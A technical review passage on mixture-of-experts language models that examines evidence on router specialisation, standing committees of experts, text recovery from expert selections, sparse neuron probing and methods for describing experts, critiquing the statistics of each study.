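Results from 2024 conflict on what these maps show. Mixtral 8x7B, an early open model with eight experts per layer, became the standard example of a router that does not select experts by topic. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick describe its experts as not very specialised, and suspect that the developers made them from copies of one dense network. *Not All Experts are Equal* (2024) found some preferences in the same model. It counted how often the router chose each pair of experts together on web text and on mathematics problems, in an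 early, a middle and a late layer. Some pairs were more common than others, particularly on mathematics. But mathematics problems repeat the same symbols and phrases, so a router that responds only to individual tokens would produce such preferences too.

The OpenMoE paper, which describes another open model, concluded that routing depends mostly on the token itself, regardless of context. Antoine, Béchet and Langlais, also in 2024, found that some experts in several models favoured particular parts of speech. These results overlap. A word like "the" is always the same part of speech, so an expert for articles looks much like an expert for "the" and "a".

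More recent evidence suggests that how much routing depends on context changes with depth. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave GPT-OSS-20B the word "apple" in an everyday text and in a text about programming. The router selected largely the same experts for both in the first layer, but the overlap shrank in later layers. This tests only one word, but the result makes sense because attention has added little context to the residual stream near the input. Wang and colleagues think OpenMoE's routing did not depend on context because the model had too little training.

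Routing also differs between languages more in some layers than in others. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that the routing of other languages diverged strongly from that of English in the first and last layers, but much less in the middle. Phi-3.5-MoE was an exception in its first layer, where it used the same few experts for every language. OLMoE showed the pattern clearly for French and Chinese but not for most other languages, perhaps because it handles them badly. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) also found that routing for English, Chinese and Arabic was most similar in the middle layers. A map of the early or late layers could therefore show differences between languages that a map of the middle layers would miss.

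A natural explanation for the overlap is that the middle layers work with meanings that the languages share. Overlap would also be high if the router chose the same experts for nearly every input. Comparing the overlap between translations of one sentence with the overlap between unrelated sentences could distinguish these explanations.

### The standing committee

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that routers choose the same experts for nearly everything. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, and grouped the subjects into nine domains, such as physics, the humanities, and law and business. For each domain and layer, they averaged the router's weights over the questions and took the k experts with the highest averages. The Jaccard similarity between the domains' sets was about 0.87 in all three models they studied. The table adds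 two values for comparison, both calculated from k and E alone.

| Model | k of E | Similarity between domains | Similarity of random sets | Gini coefficient | 1 − k/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The similarity is far above chance. Wang, Xu and colleagues then looked for a smaller core of experts in each layer. They kept experts that ranked in the top k for more than 80% of the domains, then chose those with the best trade-off between high average rank and stable rank. The resulting "standing committee" had one to five members per layer and received up to 70.5% of the routing weight. Function words such as "the" and "in", and openings such as "Which" and "Suppose", repeatedly went to committee members, while technical terms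 were spread over many experts.

The measurements show that the same experts recur, but not that a few of them dominate the others chosen with them. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when all experts receive equal weight to nearly 1 when one expert receives everything. If a router always chose the same k of its E experts and weighted them equally, the coefficient would be 1 − k/E, and the measured values are only slightly higher. Qwen3's smaller k/E is enough to explain its higher coefficient, which Wang, Xu and colleagues interpret as a sign that larger pools of experts increase the dominance of a few. Similarly, the committee with 70.5% of the weight has four members in a model that selects six experts, and four of six equally weighted experts would receive 67%.

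The recurrence may also be due to where the routing was recorded. Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded it at the last token of each question, unless they state otherwise. Multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way whatever the subject, for example with a request for the answer, so a law question and a chemistry question can have the same last token, at a point where the model is preparing the same kind of response. The overlap might be much lower on the words that differ between the questions.

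A check on ordinary web text in ten languages partly addresses this concern. DeepSeek-V2-Lite again had small committees of one to four experts. In six of the 14 layers the paper lists for web text, though, the committee shares no experts with the one found on MMLU. So the model seems to have a core of experts for each kind of input more than a single core for all inputs.

Wang, Xu and colleagues also suppressed the committee in one layer at a time. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 39% to 12% for an early layer and to 3% for a late one, and the share of unanswered questions rose from 3% to more than 35%. The committee clearly matters, but the researchers didn't suppress other experts with similar routing weights for comparison, so the results can't show that it matters more than those experts do.

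### Information that people can't read

Routing varies enough that the record of selected experts contains a great deal of information about the text. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tried to reconstruct the text given to GPT-OSS-20B using only the model's expert selections, without the router's scores or the experts' outputs. They ran the model on 100 million tokens of web text, in 32-token pieces, and trained a decoder on the pairs of text and routing.

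A small network given the selections for one token at a time identified 63.1% of tokens exactly. A transformer given the selections for all 32 tokens together identified 91.2%. The vocabulary has about 201,000 tokens, so guessing would almost never succeed.

The result is less surprising given the number of possible patterns. There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 experts from 32, so the selections can carry at most about 15 bits of information per layer, or 363 bits over 24 layers. Nuriyev and Kulp estimated an upper limit of 206 bits per token from the selections that actually occurred. Identifying one token out of 201,000 takes fewer than 18 bits. Even if a core of experts recurs on most inputs, the remaining selections can still vary enough to identify the token.

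A person still can't read the record directly. Decoding relied on a mapping learned from 100 million examples, and the better decoder could also use regularities of language to infer a doubtful token from its neighbours. Nuriyev and Kulp present the result as a privacy risk, since someone who can observe which experts run may be able to recover a user's text. The result is less useful for interpretability, because an investigator usually has the text already and wants to know what the model does with it. The test used every layer, short pieces of text and a decoder trained on the same model. Accuracy fell when the researchers replaced some of the recorded experts with random ones.

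### Similar vectors, similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer an explanation for why maps show clusters. The router is linear, so the difference between two tokens' scores is P(hᵢ − hⱼ), where P is the router's matrix and hᵢ and hⱼ are the tokens' vectors, or hidden states. Tokens with similar vectors therefore get similar scores.

Their first proposition makes this precise. It splits the difference between the two vectors into a part along the r directions in which the data vary most and a remainder. If Π is the projection onto those r directions, then

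‖Phᵢ − Phⱼ‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ · ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

The first term on the right is the distance between the tokens along the main directions, multiplied by the largest factor by which the router can stretch it. The second term covers everything else and is small if the main directions account for most of the variation.

In the middle layers of five models, they compared all pairs of tokens within 16 web texts and found that tokens with similar vectors always had similar scores. They also compared whole texts, 100 from the web and 100 about mathematics, and found that texts with more similar average vectors used more similar experts. A web text and a mathematics text tended to have less similar vectors than two texts from the same source. This accounts for the clusters in maps of topics. On this view, the router separates mathematics from other text only because the model's vectors already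 do.

In their abstract, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick go further and call similarity of hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar use of experts. "Necessary" conflicts with their own results, because they found many pairs of tokens with very different hidden states and similar router scores. The formula allows this because it only sets an upper limit on the difference in scores. For example, if a router's scores depend only on the first coordinate, the hidden states (1, 0) and (1, 100) get identical scores. They acknowledge this elsewhere in the paper and give it as a reason why experts may be even harder to understand than hidden states.

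The "sufficient" half holds for scores but only approximately for selections. If two experts have scores of 1.00 and 0.99 and the layer selects one of them, a tiny change in the vector can reverse the choice. In an experiment in the paper's appendix, the researchers reduced each token's vector from 2,048 directions to the 1,200 that matter most in the data and ran the router again. The top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the expert in sixth place changed for more than 40% of tokens. A binary record counts every selected expert as one, whatever its rank, so these near-ties add noise to any map that ignores the weights.

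The second proposition concerns load balancing. Suppose that every token's vector is a shared part μ plus an individual part ξᵢ, and that the individual parts average out to zero. For small scores, the softmax is nearly linear, so the average probability of each expert over the batch depends only on μ:

average probability of expert e ≈ 1/E + (1/E) · [(Pμ)ₑ − mean of Pμ over all experts]

The experts are used equally when the bracket is zero for every expert, meaning the shared part raises all scores by the same amount. If μ adds 3 to one expert's score and 1 to another's, most tokens go to the first. Balancing pushes both amounts towards 2, so that only the individual parts determine the choice.

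Load balancing therefore trains the router to ignore whatever the tokens in a batch have in common, including their topic if the batch covers only one. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that this could explain an earlier finding that experts lose their specialisation when developers balance the load within small batches. This reasoning also gives a mathematical form to Lasy and colleagues' argument about batches with few subjects.

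The proof covers a router trained only for balance, with a simplified penalty, so real routers should show the effect only partly. GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which were trained with a load-balancing penalty, suppress the strongest shared direction, while Moonlight and Trinity-Mini, which were trained without one, don't. But Moonlight and Trinity-Mini also used a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. The vectors also grew more alike with depth in GPT-OSS-20B but not in Trinity-Mini, so Trinity-Mini's router had less to suppress. These comparisons are consistent with the proposition, but they don't establish that the penalty causes the suppression.

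### Where the maps stop matching human categories

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found much less order in the routing of individual problems than this account suggests for whole data sets. They took solutions by 60 language models to 30 problems from a mathematics competition, and passed the solutions through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together accounted for 80% of the selections, and compared the lists by Jaccard similarity.

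Solutions to the same problem by different authors were only about 60% similar in their use of experts. This was no higher than the similarity between one author's solutions to different problems, and well below the similarity between one author's repeated attempts at the same problem. The problem therefore influenced the use of experts no more than the author, whose identity includes habits of wording, format and method.

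The 60% alone is weak evidence of how similar the solutions are, because the similarity expected by chance depends on how evenly a model uses its experts. If a model used all its experts equally, a list covering 80% of selections would contain 80% of the experts, and two random lists of that size would be about 67% similar. If half of the experts covered 80% of selections, two random lists would be only 33% similar. The argument relies on the comparison between the three kinds of pairs, which doesn't depend on this baseline.

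Another experiment followed routing from the prompt into the model's response. The researchers gave Ling-mini, a model trained to follow instructions, pairs of related requests. One pair asked for different concepts in the same style, another asked for one concept in plain and in mathematical language, and a third asked for solutions in different languages. While the model read the prompts, the two requests in each pair used almost the same experts. Once it began to write, routing stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the prompt's routing did not predict which. The experiment used only three kinds of pairs, but it shows that a map of prompts can miss differences that appear in the responses. Many maps, including the MMLU maps of the standing committee, use only prompts.

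Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave GPT-OSS-20B a difficult exam question and an unrelated encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon. While processing these texts, the model used nearly the same experts for both in its later layers. To test how general this was, the researchers kept only the 12 of 32 experts that a single handwritten paragraph used most in each of the last two layers. Removing the other 20 raised the model's prediction error by less than 10% on prompts about four different topics. The error rose substantially when the texts also included responses, so the removed experts mattered mainly for writing responses rather than reading prompts.

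Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that this comes from the format of the model's responses. GPT-OSS-20B always begins with the same few formatting tokens before it starts to reason, and its last layers may already be preparing those tokens while it processes the prompt. Two findings support this: the overlap shrinks when the researchers remove the chat formatting around the prompt, and ERNIE-4.5, which doesn't write out its reasoning first, shows no comparable collapse. If they are right, labels for late-layer experts based on the text routed to them are misleading, because the router is responding to what the model is about to write.

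## Tests of neurons and experts in trained models

A map of routing compares texts or tokens, so it can't show whether a neuron or expert has one meaning. Two studies from 2026 tested this in trained language models, and their conclusions seem to contradict each other. Herbst and colleagues found that neurons inside experts are closer to having a single meaning than neurons in dense models, and that most experts can each be described in one sentence. Lasy and colleagues found that a typical expert handles unrelated things. The first study tested neurons, and also experts when they contribute most, while the second tested why the router selects an expert.

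### Looking for a concept in one neuron

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a token is a verb, the layer contains that information in some form. An ordinary probe reads every neuron in the layer, so its success doesn't show whether the information is in one neuron or spread over hundreds. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) proposed sparse probing, which limits the probe to at most k neurons.

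Herbst and colleagues applied this to 58 concepts, such as "this token is inside a LaTeX superscript". For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half with the property and half without. They then took one component of a model, either a single expert or the whole feed-forward layer of a dense model, and recorded its neurons' activations on those tokens. For an expert, they kept only the tokens that the router had sent to it. Each neuron j got a score for how differently it behaves on the two groups:

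aⱼ = |average activation on positives − average activation on negatives|

They kept the k neurons with the highest scores, trained a logistic regression on those neurons using three quarters of the tokens, and tested it on the rest. They repeated this for every layer and every expert, with k from 1 to 64, and reported the best result in the whole model for each concept and each k.

The result is an F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds:

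F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 100 tokens are in superscripts and the probe classifies 120 tokens as superscript, 90 of them correctly, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.9 and its F1 is about 0.82.

Comparing probe scores at small and large k shows how concentrated a concept is. If a probe using one neuron scores nearly as well as a probe using 64, the concept nearly has its own neuron. If the score is poor at k = 1 and rises as the probe uses more neurons, the concept is spread across multiple neurons.

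The study covered six dense models and six MoE models, matched where possible by the number of parameters active per token. The concepts included parts of speech, LaTeX structures, elements of program code, and simple properties of text such as containing a digit. The MoE models did better in all four categories, and the gap was largest at k = 1, where the best expert often scored nearly perfectly while the dense models did badly on some concepts.

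To check whether the MoE models did better only because they have more parameters, Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE-1B-7B with the dense OLMo-7B, which has about as many parameters in total but uses all of them on every token. OLMoE still scored much higher. They also found that models with sparser routing had more monosemantic neurons. Mixtral-8x7B, which selects two of eight experts, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects eight of 128. They conclude that sparse routing is the main cause of the difference, and that the industry's move towards sparser models is making models more monosemantic.

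A good score at k = 1 shows only that a neuron separates the concept from the negative examples in the test. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. A neuron that responds to any person's name will pass if all the negative examples are random tokens, and one that responds to any political content will pass if they are all names of people who aren't politicians. They thought the method couldn't yet support firm claims about monosemanticity. They also found neurons in dense models, mostly in the middle layers, that seem dedicated to properties such as "this is Python code", so the two kinds of model differ at most in degree.

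The same limit applies to the LaTeX concepts, which Herbst and colleagues tested on tokens from a collection of scientific papers. A neuron that responds to both superscripts and cooking recipes could pass that test, because scientific papers contain few recipes.

### What choosing the best expert does to the gap

Reporting the best result over all experts and layers gives MoE models many more chances at a high score than dense models. The table shows how many, using the layer counts and widths that Herbst and colleagues list. The last column gives the average number of tokens for testing each component, which is 1,250 (a quarter of 5,000) for a dense layer and 1,250 × k/E for an expert.

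| Model | k/E | Components to choose from | Neurons in them | Test tokens per component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B (dense) | – | 16 | 0.13 million | 1,250 |
| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 32 | 0.35 million | 1,250 |
| Qwen3-4B (dense) | – | 36 | 0.35 million | 1,250 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.25 | 256 | 3.7 million | 312 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.13 | 1,024 | 1.0 million | 156 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.06 | 6,144 | 4.7 million | 78 |

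At k = 1, each component contributes one candidate neuron per concept, so OLMo-7B has 32 candidates for each concept and OLMoE has 1,024. The comparison controls for total parameters but not for the number of candidates.

Part of this advantage may be real, since a model with more neurons is more likely to contain a clean one for any given concept. But its typical neuron may be no cleaner. A model with one perfect neuron for superscripts gets a perfect score even if its other thousand neurons are muddled.

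The other part is luck, which could produce a large gap in this design even if experts were no better than dense layers. For a rough calculation, suppose that every component's chosen neuron has a true accuracy of 75%. With 1,250 test tokens, measured accuracy is typically off by about 1.2 percentage points, so the best of 36 dense layers would score about 78%. With 78 test tokens, it is typically off by about 4.9 points, so the best of 6,144 experts would score about 92%. This calculation treats the errors as independent and uses accuracy in place of F1, so it isn't an estimate of the bias in the published results.

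Chance would also produce the trend with routing sparsity. As k/E falls from Mixtral to Qwen3, the number of components rises 24-fold and the number of test tokens per component falls to a quarter. Both changes raise the best score expected by chance. The number of neurons alone doesn't explain the trend, because Mixtral has more neurons than OLMoE.

Choosing the best expert on one set of tokens and scoring it on another would remove the effect of luck, but the paper doesn't describe doing this. One could also equalize the number of candidates by splitting each dense layer into random blocks of 1,024 neurons and selecting one candidate neuron from each block.

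Testing only the tokens that reach an expert could also widen the gap. Suppose a neuron responds to superscripts and to chess, and the router never sends chess to its expert. In a dense model, the same neuron would fire on chess tokens, which could lower its precision as a superscript detector. Inside the expert, it appears to respond only to superscripts. This is arguably a fair description of the neuron in use, since it never runs on chess, and Herbst and colleagues say that the router has already acted as a coarse filter. However, the test also leaves out superscripts that never reach the expert. If the expert receives one eighth of all superscripts and its neuron detects nearly all of those, the neuron has a recall close to 1 in the test but finds only about 12% of the superscripts in the text.

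The filter has a further effect, which comes from F1 itself. Consider a probe that ignores its input and always says yes. It finds every true case, so its recall is 1, and its precision equals the share p of positive examples in the test. Its score is therefore

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

A probe that labels every token positive gets an F1 score of 0.67 when half the tokens are positive and 0.95 when 90% are. The researchers collect a balanced set of 5,000 tokens, but the router can send an unbalanced subset to an expert. If 90% of the tokens that one expert receives are nouns, a probe for nouns can score 0.95 on that expert without any informative neuron, and a search for the best score will tend to find such experts. The paper doesn't mention rebalancing the tokens after routing. A dense layer receives all the tokens, so its test stays balanced.

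A later study by Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*, avoids this particular problem. They repeated the design with 20 concepts that describe what a user wants from a response, such as a formal or casual style. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a probe's accuracy on positives and its accuracy on negatives, so a probe that always predicts yes gets 50% however unbalanced the test is. The MoE models still did better than dense models with similar active parameters, and the gap remained wide at k = 1. They used about 100,000 tokens per concept, so the average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would have about 1,600 test tokens, compared with 78 in the study by Herbst and colleagues.

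These results make it less likely that unbalanced or tiny samples explain the whole gap. But the larger samples are less informative than their size suggests, because the tokens for each class come from only about 100 responses. Every token in a response gets the same label, so a neuron can separate the classes by responding to the topics of a few long responses. Islam and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing the best of many components favours MoE models, especially at k = 1. They say they mitigate this by selecting on test data and reporting test scores, but that doesn't help, because an expert that scores well on those tokens by chance is both chosen and reported. They also point out that their dense models had different training data, and that a probe shows whether information is present, not whether the model uses it.

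The probing results fit the toy models' prediction that routing reduces overlap between features. The advantage appears with two different metrics, so it is probably at least partly real, but its size and the trend with routing sparsity are much less certain.

### One sentence per expert

Herbst and colleagues next asked whether a whole expert has a describable role. They ran the models on two million tokens of varied text, split into 32-token pieces. For each expert, they ranked the pieces by the expert's largest single contribution to the residual stream and kept the top 40. They measured the contribution as the expert's router weight times the length of its output vector, g · ‖E(x)‖.

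A language model read 20 pieces of text on which an expert had been active, together with the words that the expert's output promoted most strongly where it was most active, and wrote a label of up to 12 words. A second language model then had to decide which of 20 new pieces fit the label. Ten were other pieces on which the expert had been active, and ten were pieces on which other experts in the layer had been active. The researchers did this for all experts in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of ERNIE-4.5 and Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 1,100 experts in total. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8, and Qwen3, the model with the sparsest routing, had the highest average.

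Some of the labels are very specific. One expert in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX formulas, and another OLMoE expert completes terms from role-playing games. An expert in Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran and makes place names and phrases typical of a census more likely in the output. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform narrow tasks, rather than specializing in broad subjects such as biology or simply processing particular tokens. In a plain-language summary, they say that this settles a long-running debate.

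The scores support a narrower conclusion, because the labels describe only the text where an expert contributes most. An average OLMoE expert receives about 250,000 of the two million tokens, but its label and the test of that label both come from the 40 pieces of text where it contributed most. In the paper's case study of the role-playing expert, most of the tokens the router sends to the expert are common words such as "and", "of" and "into", and its largest contributions come where game vocabulary is likely to follow. The label "completes role-playing vocabulary" therefore describes those contributions well but poorly predicts when the expert runs.

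Many labels also fit several experts. In the fifth layer of ERNIE-4.5, one expert has the label "Mid-word syllables in proper nouns and technical terms", and another has "Mid-word tokens within technical terms, URLs, and proper nouns". At least a dozen other experts in that layer have similar labels. Rescoring each expert with its neighbour's label would show how much of the F1 depends on the label being specific to that expert.

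A low score can mean that the description is bad or that the expert has no short description. For example, the label for one expert in OLMoE's twelfth layer was about completing common abbreviations, because 11 of its 20 examples contained "i.e.". The other examples included the first letters of "Answers", "jungle" and the name "Nissen", as well as file paths and web addresses. The label scored 0.46, which Herbst and colleagues attribute to the language model's focus on the most frequent pattern. A better label might be "continues a string from its first letters", which would make this a single task, but the expert might instead do several things.

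Herbst and colleagues designed a trigger-and-target test to check whether the labels are informative about the model's output. They picked ten random experts from each of three OLMoE layers and had a language model write 20 prompts for each expert, using only the expert's label. Each prompt has a trigger word, where the expert should become active, and a target word, which the expert should promote. For example, in "We need to address the ...", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room".

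They then estimated how much each expert in the layer raised the target word's score. A model turns the final residual stream into one score per word by multiplying it by a matrix that has a column for each word. Each expert's output is added to the residual stream, so multiplying that output by the target word's column gives the expert's approximate share of the word's score. On most prompts, the labelled expert was the largest contributor in its layer or among the top eight. On prompts written for other experts, the router didn't select it in 80% of cases.

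OLMoE selects eight of 64 experts per token, and an expert that doesn't run contributes zero, so being among the top eight contributors means little more than being selected. A randomly chosen expert would go unselected on 87.5% of tokens, so the 80% on control prompts is no better than chance. But the router usually selected the labelled expert on prompts written from its label, when chance would give 12.5%, so a label based on 20 extreme examples does predict routing on new sentences that closely match it.

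The test measures the expert's share of the word's score without removing the expert from the model. Other experts might have promoted the same word without it, so a large share doesn't establish that the prediction depended on that expert.

To support the claim about narrow tasks, Herbst and colleagues also sorted the model's vocabulary into clusters of related words and measured how each expert's distribution over the clusters differed from the average for its layer. They calculated this difference, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, separately for the tokens an expert receives and the words its output promotes. For the bracket-closing expert, the input divergence was 0.01 with 10 clusters and 0.07 with 5,000, while the output divergence rose from 0.05 to 0.35. So this expert receives nearly the same mix of tokens as the rest of its layer but promotes a very unusual set of words.

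In late layers generally, the output scores were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues take this as evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. But some increase is inevitable, because every expert would score zero with a single cluster, and splitting a cluster can raise the divergence but never lower it. The 10 clusters also may not correspond to subjects. The only example the paper gives from that set consists of word stems such as "analys" and "correl", and a cluster for economics appears only among the examples from the set of 1,000. A biology expert could therefore score low with 10 clusters because none of them is about biology.

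### Superposed specialisation

Lasy and colleagues argue that text contains far more fine-grained categories than a layer has experts, so several categories must share an expert. They call these categories micro-domains; "diseases" and "anatomy" are micro-domains of medicine. If related micro-domains share an expert, the expert has a coherent subject. Under what they call the superposed specialisation hypothesis, unrelated micro-domains share an expert instead, much as unrelated features share a neuron in a dense network.

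They give two theoretical reasons to expect this. The first is interference. Diseases and anatomy often occur together, so their features would interfere with each other inside a shared expert, while diseases and electronic components seldom occur together and can share an expert with little interference. This argument is weaker for experts than for neurons, because the router handles each token separately. "Liver" and "hepatitis" in one sentence are different tokens, so their features interfere only to the extent that attention has mixed them into the same vector. There is also a reason to expect the opposite, since related topics may need the same intermediate computations and could save neurons by sharing them.

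The second reason is load balancing, which scatters a subject's tokens over many experts if the batch covers few subjects. Lasy and colleagues note that OLMoE's batches contain four million tokens, which is enough text for a wide mix of subjects. The argument would apply to OLMoE only if the load-balancing penalty were calculated on much smaller pieces of the batch.

The main evidence comes from SAEs. For each expert, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 SAE features that best explained why the router selected it. A language model described each feature, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. They counted how many clusters each expert's 20 features fell into. An expert that handles one coherent subject should have a count of 1. The average count was 10.8 for OLMoE's last layer and 11.3 for layer 20 of GPT-OSS-20B.

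For comparison, if 20 features were assigned at random to 50 equal clusters, each cluster would be empty with probability (49/50)²⁰ ≈ 0.67, so the features would occupy about 50 × 0.33 ≈ 16.6 clusters. Lasy and colleagues conclude that experts have some thematic coherence but are far from having a single subject.

Real clusters are rarely equal in size, which lowers the number of clusters that randomly chosen features would occupy. If five of the 50 clusters held half of all features, 20 random features would occupy about 13 clusters. Experts may therefore be closer to random than the comparison with 16.6 suggests. Shuffling the features among the experts and recounting the clusters would give a proper baseline.

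On the other hand, expecting a count of 1 is too strict, even for an expert with a coherent subject. The 50 clusters have to cover everything a model represents, so the features of an expert on medicine could easily fall into separate clusters for drugs, body parts and statistics. The method also allows each feature to appear on only one expert's list. If three experts share the medical features, each gets a third of them and fills the rest of its list with weaker ones, which probably raises the count. And since the clusters group features by meaning, an expert that performs one operation in many contexts would look incoherent. For example, the bracket-closing expert might have separate features for matrices, fractions and citations. Lasy and colleagues raise this possibility and leave open whether experts group inputs that look alike or inputs that need the same processing.

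In a second test, the researchers ran GPT-OSS-20B on about ten million tokens from 16 sources, including scientific papers, program code and legal documents, to see whether experts specialize by source. For each expert and source, they divided the source's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. Most of these ratios were close to 1, although some experts were strongly skewed towards one source. If experts were divided by source, most ratios would be near 0 and a few would be very high. The result is evidence against broad specialists such as a "code expert", but experts that specialize in coherent subjects found across the sources would also give ratios near 1.

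### Describing why the router selects an expert

If an expert has several unrelated triggers, a description based on its most extreme examples will probably miss some of them. Lasy and colleagues' method, RouterInterp, therefore looks for the triggers one at a time.

RouterInterp estimates how much each active SAE feature adds to an expert's margin, which is the expert's score minus the score it must beat to be selected. Suppose a router selects four experts, expert A has a score of 2.1, and the fourth-highest score among the other experts is 1.8. A is then selected with a margin of 0.3. If a feature for injuries adds 0.5 to this margin, removing it would lower the margin to about −0.2 and A would not be selected, so the feature is one reason for A's selection. RouterInterp keeps the best 45 features for each expert, favouring those that add more to the margin on tokens where the expert is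 selected than on other tokens.

For each of these features, it collects passages where the feature is active and groups them by whether the router selects the expert. A language model reads both groups for all 45 features and writes one description that merges similar triggers and keeps distinct ones separate.

According to its description, an expert in layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B responds to words for injuries such as "bruised", to code and other technical notation, to the endings of brand names, and to electronic components such as diodes. Another responds to C++ preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices.

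To score the descriptions, Lasy and colleagues gave a language model 100 passages per expert. The router had sent at least one token to the expert in 15 of the passages and none in the other 85. The researchers highlighted the tokens sent to the expert in those 15 passages and random tokens in the rest, and the language model judged whether the highlighted tokens fit the description. They scored other methods the same way, including the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues. The table gives average F1 scores.

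| Method | GPT-OSS-20B | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering yes | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Labels by the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The improvement over the token list on GPT-OSS-20B is about 65%, although Lasy and colleagues gave 57% in an earlier abstract. The gain seems to come from grouping the evidence by feature. When the language model read whole, ungrouped passages on which the expert was active, its descriptions scored 0.42.

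A score of 0.49 is still far from a reliable account. On GPT-OSS-20B, RouterInterp had an average recall of 0.64 and a precision of 0.47. At those rates, if 15 of 100 passages were true cases, it would find about ten of them and raise about eleven false alarms. The descriptions are also long, because every extra trigger needs its own clause. Going from 25 to 45 features adds about 90 tokens to a description but only about 0.03 to its score. Some clauses are very broad, which may explain some of the false alarms. For example, "code and other technical notation" fits a large share of technical text.

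The judging may be part of the problem. In a check with 150 examples, two people agreed with each other on 81%, and a person and the language model agreed on 86%. The language model is thus a reasonable substitute for a person, but people often disagree about whether a passage fits a description.

### Why the same labels can score 0.8 and 0.3

On OLMoE, the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues scored mostly above 0.8 in their own test and 0.31 on average in the test of Lasy and colleagues. These scores aren't directly comparable because the tests had different shares of positive examples. Always answering yes would score about 0.67 in the first test, where half of the examples were positive, and about 0.26 in the second, where 15% were. Lasy and colleagues give both baselines and warn against comparing the absolute scores.

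The different baselines explain only part of the drop. If a label leads the judge to accept 80% of true cases and 20% of false ones, a test with ten of each gives eight hits and two false alarms, for an F1 of 0.80. With 15 true cases and 85 false ones, the same label and judge give 12 hits and 17 false alarms. Precision falls to 0.41 and F1 to 0.55 because there are many more false cases to accept by mistake. The rest of the drop, from 0.55 to 0.31, must have another cause.

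One likely cause is the choice of examples. Herbst and colleagues tested labels on the passages where an expert contributed most, which resemble the passages the labels came from. Lasy and colleagues used passages for which the router selected the expert, whether or not it contributed much. Their judge was also stricter, because it was instructed to reject passages that shared only a word or a topic with the description. In their test, the labels for 19% of OLMoE's experts were so narrow that they scored exactly zero. Such scores would be expected if an expert's most extreme examples came from one dominant trigger and its ordinary activity came from many others.

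The proportion of true cases in a test can change which method looks best. On GPT-OSS-20B, the descriptions written from ungrouped passages had a precision of 0.30 and a recall of 0.81, which implies that the judge accepted about a third of the false cases, compared with about 13% for RouterInterp. If one treats these averages as coming from a single expert and recalculates F1 for a balanced test, the ungrouped descriptions score about 0.76 and RouterInterp about 0.72. Broad descriptions lose this advantage over precise ones when true cases are rare, because the judge then accepts more false cases for each true one.

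Lasy and colleagues chose 15% because it is close to the 12.5% of tokens that one expert receives in both models. That makes sense for judging single tokens, but their positive and negative examples are whole passages. An expert that receives one token in eight will receive at least one in most passages that aren't very short. Passages in which it receives none are therefore unusual, and may be easy to recognise because their subject is far from anything the expert handles.

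### Clean neurons and mixed reasons

The two studies' findings about neurons and routing can both be true of one expert. Consider an expert with two neurons, and suppose that the model represents injuries and diodes as directions u and v, at right angles and of length one. The first neuron measures how much of u a token's vector contains, and the second how much of v. The router's score for the expert is the token's match with u + v. Then

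| Token | Vector | Router's score | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bruised" | u | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "diode" | v | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a token with neither | at right angles to both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each neuron in an expert can have one meaning, and so would pass a probe with k = 1, even if the router selects the expert for two unrelated reasons. No single subject then describes when the expert runs. Lasy and colleagues make the same distinction when they discuss the toy networks of Chaudhari and colleagues, who measured how cleanly an expert's weights store features, not how closely related the reasons for selecting it are.

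Someone who sees only the routing can't tell whether this expert was selected for injuries or for diodes. The other experts selected for the token might resolve the ambiguity. Lasy and colleagues suggest that combinations of experts, or a token's path across layers, may be easier to interpret than individual experts.

The example also shows why evidence that a feature goes to one expert doesn't establish that the expert has a single meaning. Islam and colleagues found a feature in Qwen3-30B-A3B that tracks how much expertise the user's audience has. The router sent 52% of the tokens on which this feature was active to one of 128 experts. That is a very high concentration, but if the feature is rare, it could still be active on only a small share of the expert's tokens. Lasy and colleagues make this point about experts that favour one language and experts whose removal changes a model's behaviour.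 Such results show that the expert takes part in something, but not what else it does.

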